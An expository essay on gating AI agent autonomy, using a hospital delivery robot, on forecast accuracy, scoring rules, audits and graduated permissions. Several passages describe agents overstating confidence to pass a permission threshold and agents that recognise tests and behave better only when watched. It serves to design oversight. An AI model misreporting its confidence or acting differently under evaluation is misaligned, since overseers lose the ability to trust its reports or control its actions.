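Let *p* be the true chance of success, *r* the confidence that the agent states and *t* the threshold. The agent's accuracy is scored by the Brier score, and it also receives a reward *A* if it may act. Leaving out the part of the score that doesn't depend on *r*, its expected payoff is

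*V*(*r*) = −(*r* − *p*)² + *A* if *r* ≥ *t*, and −(*r* − *p*)² otherwise.

If *p* is below *t*, the best honest payoff is 0, from stating *r* = *p*. The cheapest way through the gate is to state exactly *t*, which pays *A* − (*t* − *p*)². Overstating therefore pays whenever

*A* > (*t* − *p*)².

If the true chance is 0.7 and an agent must report at least 0.9 to be allowed to act, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Overstating raises the expected score by 0.04, so the agent benefits from overstating if the reward for acting outweighs that difference. The combined payoff is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule.

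An assessor who knows the size of the reward can compensate by raising the threshold. To admit only tasks with a success chance of at least 0.7 when *A* is 0.04, the assessor sets the threshold at 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. This method cannot enforce a minimum chance of 0.9, because the threshold would have to be 1.1 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even with a threshold of 1, the agent would gain by claiming certainty for every task with a true chance above 0.8.

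Lovén and colleagues call the general result a trilemma between helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. If an agent can't do some tasks reliably, it can't always act alone while also choosing the most useful action and stating its true confidence. It can give up autonomy by asking permission, calibration by overstating its confidence, or helpfulness by choosing an easier task that it can honestly expect to complete.

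The result uses a strict definition of calibration: the stated confidence must be right for each task. Suppose half of the robot's trips have a 99 percent chance of success and half have an 81 percent chance. If the robot states 90 percent for all of them, it is calibrated overall, like forecaster A, and every trip meets a 90 percent threshold, including those with an 81 percent chance.

The requirement bases permission to act on a good record rather than on high confidence about one task, so the robot gains nothing directly by overstating its confidence. A pass mark can still reward overstating, however. Suppose the robot must achieve a Brier score of 0.09 or lower on 20 independent events, and correctly estimates that each has an 80 percent chance of happening. If it forecasts 80 percent for each, it passes only if at most one event fails to happen, which has a probability of 7 percent.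 If it forecasts 90 percent, it passes with up to two such failures, which raises the probability to 21 percent. Overstating helps less when the test includes more forecasts.

### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, on 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model answered each question up to 32 times. The researchers calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it had given to the words. A program then selected the answer with the best payoff, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. They tested 540 combinations of the number of answers, bonus size, threshold and random seed.

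Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the Brier score by 50 percent compared with taking a single answer. When the bonus had four times the weight of accuracy, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41 percent worse than with no bonus. On questions where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66 percent of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 percent of single answers and 19 percent of answers selected at random. Two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, showed the same pattern.

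The experiment confirms that a selection rule with this payoff produces overconfident answers just above the threshold. It doesn't show that an agent learns to overstate its confidence, because the researchers didn't train the model and the selection program had access to which answers were correct. The researchers disclose that they revised two of their five statistical tests after setting the original plan. An earlier version asked the model to state its confidence in words, but the stated confidence was 100 percent for 93 percent of the selected answers and 95 percent for the rest, which left little room for inflation.

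### How many observations reveal the overstatement

An assessor can detect overstatement by comparing stated confidence with the actual success rate, but small overstatements take a long time to find. If Δ is the amount of overstatement and the assessor accepts a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, a sufficient number of observations is

2 ln(20) / Δ².

| Overstatement | Sufficient observations |
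|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |

These figures are conservative. For an agent that states 90 percent confidence and succeeds 70 percent of the time, a calculation specific to those rates gives about 40. But Lovén and colleagues prove that no method avoids the quadratic growth, so halving the overstatement roughly quadruples the number required. An agent that claims certainty is the exception, since one failure disproves that claim.

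### Commitment and a separate critic

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. Under commitment, the assessor fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone, and the agent passes every other task, and any task with too low a chance of success, to a competent person. In the hospital, porters would take those trips. The agent must also report its true confidence, and the proof assumes that somebody can block any departure from this. A hospital that could enforce honest reports would already have avoided most of the problem. The list of permitted actions is more practical, because staff can check where a robot went without knowing its true confidence.

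Under role separation, one component chooses the action and a critic estimates its probability of success. The critic is trained only for accuracy and gets no reward when the agent is allowed to act, so it has no incentive to overstate that probability. However, it needs as much knowledge of the task as the component that acts. Small errors in its estimates also matter more than the Brier score suggests. If the estimates are typically off by 5 points, the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0025, but many tasks just below the threshold will get through. Halving the error cuts the Brier penalty to a quarter but only halves the number of these mistakes.

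In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious form of role separation called Scientist AI. It is a predictor with no goals of its own. It develops theories to explain what it observes and uses them to estimate the probability of an event. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another agent's proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that chance was too high.

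Such a predictor would have no reason to flatter the agent, and it could stop an agent that foresees harm and doesn't care, which a test of the agent's own forecasts can't do. But the predictor's good record wouldn't show that the agent itself is competent. For example, the predictor might know that the pharmacy door shuts early even if the robot doesn't. The robot would learn nothing from a year of blocked actions unless somebody used the refusals to teach it.

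The hospital could accept this and rely on the predictor, as long as the predictor checks every action in time and nobody can bypass it. The hospital would then have to apply the requirement to the predictor, which may also be unfamiliar with the building, by scoring its forecasts of what the robot's actions cause there. The predictor's record would cover only the actions it had allowed. Training for accuracy alone may not make the predictor entirely neutral, because it could score well by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

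### Agents that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that an agent will behave the same way after the test as during it. Current language models sometimes recognise a test, for example because a scenario looks artificial or a file contains invented names, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Some remark on the test in their written reasoning. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

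Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on 10 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. The assessor will see the shortcut in only 2 percent of test runs. More tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10 percent.

This problem affects forecasts about an agent's own conduct much more than forecasts about its surroundings. An agent that notices the assessor can choose to do worse, but it can't use what it noticed to predict when the lift will arrive. A robot that slows down near patients only when a porter walks beside it, however, can forecast that its supervised trips will involve no near misses, and may be right every time.

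## Specifying and auditing a gate

If nobody defines a blocked corridor in advance, the hospital and the robot's manufacturer may argue about it after the trial, when both know which definition would let the robot pass. The hospital therefore has to write down the whole gate before the first forecast, in enough detail that any two people with the same records would have to reach the same verdict.

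### Nine things to fix

The table specifies the gate that the delivery robot must pass to get its first permission in its new hospital, carrying linen alone at night. The numbers are hypothetical. A jam means somebody has to move the robot or wait more than a minute for it to get out of the way.

| Item | Linen at night |
|---|---|
| Setting and boundary | Six corridors on the second floor, 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.; no newly waxed corridor until somebody has checked the robot's stopping distance there |
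| Events and time horizon | Whether each corridor will be blocked in 15 minutes' time; whether the next trip will cause a jam |
| Conditional on actions? | No for blocked corridors; yes for jams, given the route, speed and departure time |
| Reference forecaster | For corridors, how often each was blocked at that hour during the two weeks before the trial; for jams, none |
| Score and threshold | Corridors: a Brier score at least 10 percent below the reference's, and lower on at least 20 of 28 nights. Jams: at most 8 in 300 trips for which the robot forecast a risk below 5 percent |
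| Number of cases | 3,360 corridor forecasts; 300 supervised trips with a forecast risk below 5 percent; 60 staged encounters with a person who steps out, all without contact; one fire drill |
| Actions unlocked | Carrying up to 30 kg of linen on that floor at up to 0.5 metres per second, without using lifts, when the forecast risk of a jam is below 5 percent |
| Fallback | Stop beside the wall, clear of doors and exits, and call the night porter |
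| Changes that void the permission | New software, brakes, wheels or sensors; altered doors or linen timetable; any contact with a person; 13 jams within 300 trips alone; six months since the trial |

During the trial, a porter walks with the robot on every trip, even when it forecasts a high risk, so that all its forecasts can be scored. At 12 trips a night, the robot makes 336 trips in 28 nights. It reaches the required 300 if it forecasts a risk below 5 percent on about nine trips in ten.

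The half-hourly forecasts for each corridor provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because one event can decide several of them. A bed that blocks a corridor at nine o'clock may still be there at half past. The specification therefore also counts the nights on which the robot beats the reference. If the two were equally good, the robot would win on 20 or more of 28 nights only about 2 percent of the time. The 10 percent margin is a judgement about how much better the robot's forecasts should be than a table of past frequencies.

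Jams have no reference forecaster because a good robot would cause only about six in 300 trips, and a comparison based on so few events would mostly measure luck.

Collisions with patients are rarer still, so the hospital has to stage encounters in which a volunteer steps out in front of the robot. By the rule of three, 60 encounters without contact give an upper bound of 5 percent on the chance that the robot hits someone who steps out. If a patient steps out on one trip in 1,000, the risk per trip is then at most about 1 in 20,000. The 5 percent bound could be too low, because a volunteer who knows about the test may move more predictably than a confused patient at night. The one-in-1,000 rate could also be wrong, so the hospital would have to keep counting how often patients step out.

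### Where the 5 percent comes from

The limit on the risk of a jam follows from two costs. Let *c* be the cost of asking a person, *C* the cost of a mistake, and *p* the probability of a mistake if the robot acts alone. Acting alone costs *pC* on average, while asking costs *c*, so the robot should act alone only when

*p* < *c* / *C*.

Suppose a porter needs 2 minutes to answer a request and a jam takes up 40 minutes of staff time. The jam takes 20 times as long as the request, so the limit is 1/20, or 5 percent. This assumes that asking always prevents the jam. If a jam still follows the porter's advice in 1 percent of cases, asking takes *c* + 0.01*C*, or 2.4 minutes on average, and the limit rises to 6 percent.

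The trial has to show that the true risk of a jam is below 5 percent on trips the robot would make alone. The specification sets the limit at eight jams in 300 trips because, if the risk averaged 5 percent, eight or fewer jams would occur in less than 5 percent of such trials.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips and forecasts a 1 percent risk on 600 of them, 4 percent on 300 and 10 percent on 100. The table compares what happens if those forecasts are right with what happens if the robot is overconfident and the true risk is always twice the forecast.

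| True risk | Robot asks if its forecast is at least | Trips alone | Expected jams | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 5% | 900 | 18 | 920 minutes |
| Twice the forecast | 5% | 900 | 36 | 1,640 minutes |
| Twice the forecast | 2.5% | 600 | 12 | 1,280 minutes |

When its forecasts are overconfident, the robot should ask whenever it forecasts 2.5 percent or more. That saves 360 minutes compared with the old cutoff, although the robot asks on 400 trips instead of 100. If the true risk were six times the forecast, even trips with a 1 percent forecast would be too risky, and the robot should ask every time.

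The trial would usually detect a twofold error. The expected number of jams in the 300 trips would rise from 6 to 12, but the robot would still have about a 15 percent chance of causing eight or fewer. A robot with accurate forecasts has about the same chance of failing through bad luck. The average can also hide the error. The average risk on these trips would be 4 percent, which is below the limit, but the risk would be 8 percent on the trips for which the robot forecast 4 percent. The assessor should therefore count jams on those trips separately. A robot that gains from working alone also has an incentive to understate the risk, and lowering the cutoff may lead it to do so even more.

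More serious mistakes need a much lower limit. If the hospital considers hitting a patient 20,000 times as bad as asking, or as bad as losing about 670 hours of staff time, the limit is 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000. The staged encounters provide barely enough evidence to support that limit, and only at low speed on a quiet floor.

### Small and reversible actions first

A robot that has qualified to carry linen at night should not gain access to the rest of the hospital at once. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way for an agent's permission to grow and shrink with the evidence behind it. The agent's owner first sets a ceiling, which is the most that the agent may ever do. Below the ceiling, its current permission depends on evidence that meets two conditions:

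usable evidence = valid and applicable.

Evidence is valid if it is genuine and has not expired. It is applicable if the present conditions match those under which it was collected. The robot's record from 28 nights will still be valid at noon the next day, but it won't be applicable to corridors full of visitors.

Shajari compares an agent to a new employee, who usually starts with supervised, limited or reversible work. He argues against a single trust score, because skill at one task is not evidence of skill at another. The agent can ask for more permission but cannot decide whether its evidence is good enough. Withdrawing permission faster than granting it may also make sense. For the delivery robot, the order might be as follows.

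| Permission | What could go wrong | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linen at night on one floor | Somebody has to move the robot | The 28-night trial |
| Linen by day | Staff and visitors have to wait | Corridor and jam forecasts for daytime |
| Lifts at night | A patient's bed has to wait | Forecasts of lift traffic and of the delays the robot causes |
| Routine blood samples | A lost sample means taking blood again | Forecasts of delivery times and handovers |
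| Urgent blood samples | A late result delays treatment | The same forecasts for the busiest hours, with a much lower limit on risk |

Shajari tested part of his proposal on a simulated trading agent. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and evidence from normal markets justified orders of up to $10,000 without approval. When the market entered conditions that this evidence did not cover, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose orders in a practice account. It restored the $10,000 limit when the market returned to normal, though the agent itself had not changed. Given the same evidence, a less cautious policy let the agent keep trading with a $5,000 limit, so the limit also depends on the owner's tolerance for risk.

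These tests only weakly support graduated permission. They covered cutting and restoring an existing permission, but not expanding it step by step. They also involved only one prototype, and the experimenter set the market conditions, so the software did not have to detect when those conditions changed.

The ceiling protects against a good record that leads the owner to grant too much. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a similar system in which the permission at time *t* is

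*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ(proposed) ∩ *B*,

meaning only those proposed actions that also lie within the ceiling *B*. No evidence that the agent produces can raise *B*. They argue that a system may tie permission to performance only if it also has a limit "that no performance can move". A hospital could set the robot's ceiling to exclude controlled drugs and the intensive care unit. Even a perfect year of forecasts would not then open those doors unless the hospital itself changed the ceiling.

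### Why an updated agent must requalify

After a software update, the robot's existing test record comes from the old program. The update may have changed how the robot forecasts, how it chooses actions, or both. Shajari gives the example of an agent whose supporting software moves from version 17 to version 18 as it learns. The test results for version 17 don't apply to version 18 if they depended on something that changed, even if version 18 is more capable, because greater ability doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate in this building.

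Updates are only one way for a permission to become outdated. Zhang and Zhang also list new tools, tasks passed to other agents, and outside information that enters an agent's memory and starts to guide its actions. A permission can become outdated even when the agent stays the same, if its use changes. For example, a programming agent that moves from testing code to releasing it can start to affect customers. The same applies to a hospital robot approved for carrying linen if a nurse puts a blood sample in it.

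Shajari describes three ways to respond to a change in the agent:

- Suspend the affected permissions until new evidence exists, and let the agent only practise, advise or act with approval.
- Keep the permissions whose evidence still applies, and suspend the others.
- Keep a permission if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change.

If the manufacturer releases an update every month and each one requires a new 28-night trial, the robot will almost never work alone. But if the manufacturer decides which updates are too small to need a trial, it can exempt nearly all of them. A hospital could have the auditor decide instead, using a list agreed in advance. A new colour scheme for the robot's screen would need no test, a change to the battery software would need a short one, and a new world model would need the full trial.

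The hospital can also leave the old version in control while the new one runs in shadow mode. When both would take the same route at the same speed, one trip tests both versions' jam forecasts. Trips on which they would act differently still need a porter. This doesn't work for an urgent security fix, because the old version has the flaw. In that case the robot should have less freedom until the new version qualifies.

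### An audit in six steps

An auditor who works for neither the hospital nor the manufacturer could run the trial as follows.

1. Seal the forecasts. The robot's software sends each forecast to the auditor's server, which records the time, before anyone can know the outcome. If the manufacturer wants to keep the forecasts private for now, it can send a hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited it. This catches forecasts that somebody wrote or changed afterwards. The auditor must also give missing forecasts the worst score. Otherwise the manufacturer could seal 20 versions and reveal only the best. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64 percent of the time.

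2. Choose the questions. The auditor picks the exact times of the corridor forecasts and decides some of the routes by tossing a coin. This prevents the manufacturer from filling the test with easy questions. If 90 percent of the questions were about things that never change, a robot that answered the rest no better than "50 percent" would still have an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.025. Random routes also reveal mistakes about corridors that the robot would normally avoid.

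3. Include cases that the developer has not seen. The manufacturer freezes the software before the trial, and its staff and robots stay out of two of the six corridors until then. This catches software that its developers have tuned to the test. Suppose the robot beats the reference by 25 percent in the four familiar corridors and by nothing in the other two. Its average of about 17 percent would pass, so the auditor has to look at the two groups separately.

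4. Recompute the scores. The auditor starts from the original forecasts and takes outcomes from corridor cameras, door sensors and the porters' log, rather than from the robot. This catches errors in arithmetic, missing trips and convenient definitions. If the robot caused 11 jams and the manufacturer left out three because a porter was "in the way", a failure would become a pass. Zhang and Zhang make a similar point about test results and histories that an agent produces itself, which give it partial control over its own permission.

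5. Keep checking after admission. The auditor compares jams on trips alone with those on supervised trips, and sometimes stages an encounter without warning. This catches changes in the building and robots that behave better with a porter beside them. The specification suspends the robot after 13 jams within 300 trips. In any one block of 300, a robot with a true risk of 2 percent would reach 13 less than 1 percent of the time, while one whose risk had risen to 6 percent would do so about nine times in ten.

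6. Withdraw permission when necessary. The auditor needs the power to do this through a dispatch system that the robot cannot alter. This step finds no errors, but it stops a known failure from continuing. It must also cancel trips that the system has already approved. In one of Shajari's tests, the agent tried to use an approval from before its limit fell, and the software rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker.

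The audit can still miss hazards that nobody thought to stage. It can also fail to catch an agent that recognises even the unannounced checks, a problem Shajari acknowledges in his system. His system also leaves an old permission in force until somebody notices that conditions have changed.

### Testing what developers can predict

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes scoring developers' forecasts instead of agents'. In Chan's example, a regulator must approve risky AI models before release. The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then builds a more varied set of tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer, who cannot run them but predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

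A developer who can't predict how a model will do on a few new tests probably can't predict what it will do once released to the public either. Much the same reasoning supports requiring an agent to predict well before it acts in an unfamiliar setting. A regulator could respond to a developer's poor predictions by asking for more tests, requiring closer monitoring, or blocking the release until the developer predicts better.

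But Chan's test measures how well people can predict the robot's behavior, whereas the requirement tests the robot's own forecasts. The manufacturer's engineers might correctly predict that the robot will get stuck at the pharmacy door when the robot forecasts that it will get through. Chan's test would then show that the engineers understand the robot, even though the robot's forecast was wrong. A hospital could use both tests by asking the manufacturer to predict the results of the 60 staged encounters. This would take little extra time, and the hospital could do it even if the robot states no forecasts.

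Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. This is a better baseline than the 50 percent accuracy he treats as chance for yes-or-no questions, because a developer could beat 50 percent just by knowing how often such models fail. The regulator would also learn more from probabilities than from yes-or-no answers, because a developer who is 51 percent sure gives the same answer as one who is 99 percent sure.

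He also considers penalising developers more heavily for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it, since underestimates harm the public. Developers might then play safe by exaggerating every ability. He suggests that judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate, might prevent this. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by scoring predictions with a proper scoring rule and accounting for the greater harm of underestimates only when it decides what to permit, as the hospital does with its 5 percent limit.

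Chan is unsure whether such tests are worth running. A regulator might learn more by testing the model on more cases, without asking for predictions. And if nearly all developers predict equally badly, their scores won't help the regulator decide which models to approve. The first doubt matters less when tests are dangerous or expensive, because predictions then help show whether it is safe to generalise from the few tests that people can run.

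### What institutions ask for now

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety that led to a consensus document with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. Of its ten principles for managing agents, "validated deployment" is the closest to a gate. Under this principle, the criteria for releasing an agent should depend on how independently it acts, how sensitive its setting is and what it can do. There should also be criteria for updating and withdrawing the agent.

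The contributors divide the work much as the hospital's specification does. Developers build the test environments, and the organisation that uses the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to extend or restrict it. Outside evaluators then check the agent in realistic, changing conditions. The contributors also want reassessment to continue while the agent is in use, with monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. They acknowledge that testing and deployment have fewer established methods than other stages of an agent's life.

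Validated deployment leaves most of the nine items open. An organisation could follow it without naming a reference forecaster, a number of cases or a pass mark, or asking the agent to forecast anything. This lack of detail is understandable in principles meant to cover every kind of agent, but it means two hospitals could both claim to follow them after very different tests.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company has agreed to hire outside auditors, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each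 company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". That aim is close to the concern behind requiring predictive competence. An auditor could test it by having a company's agents forecast which files, accounts and networks they will use in an unfamiliar system, then comparing the forecasts with the access logs. The companies have not committed to such a test.

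### When an audit is only paperwork

The American commitments show why people may expect audits to become paperwork. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments specifies a result that would stop a company from using a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. Still, hiring one is a necessary first step, and the companies may give their auditors more power than the accord requires.

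Scoring sealed forecasts is harder to reduce to a formality than checking a manufacturer's documents, because the manufacturer can write a persuasive safety plan but can't dictate what will happen in the corridor. The weak points are the choices made before scoring starts. A hospital in a hurry could accept a poor reference forecaster, count only jams longer than ten minutes, or choose an auditor who depends on the manufacturer for work.

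One way to detect an audit that discards bad results is to count how often robots fail it. Under the hospital's specification, a robot with accurate forecasts and a 2 percent risk of a jam still fails about 15 percent of the time by chance. If 40 such robots took the test, the probability that all would pass the first time is below 1 percent. If all 40 did pass, that would suggest somebody was discarding bad results, unless the robots' risk of a jam was much lower than 2 percent, in which case the records should show far fewer jams.

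The objection is strongest when the possible harm is small. If a porter needs 15 minutes for each linen trip, the 336 supervised trips take 84 hours that the robot might have saved by working alone. The hospital could instead let the robot work alone from the start and suspend it after 13 jams, which would take up less than nine hours, so jams alone don't justify the full trial.

The trial makes more sense if the hospital also wants evidence for later permissions. The staged encounters are necessary either way, because the hospital should not wait for patients to be injured to learn about collisions. A hospital with little money for auditing could therefore keep the staged encounters, run the corridor forecasts in shadow mode at little cost, and save most of the supervised trips for lifts and blood samples.
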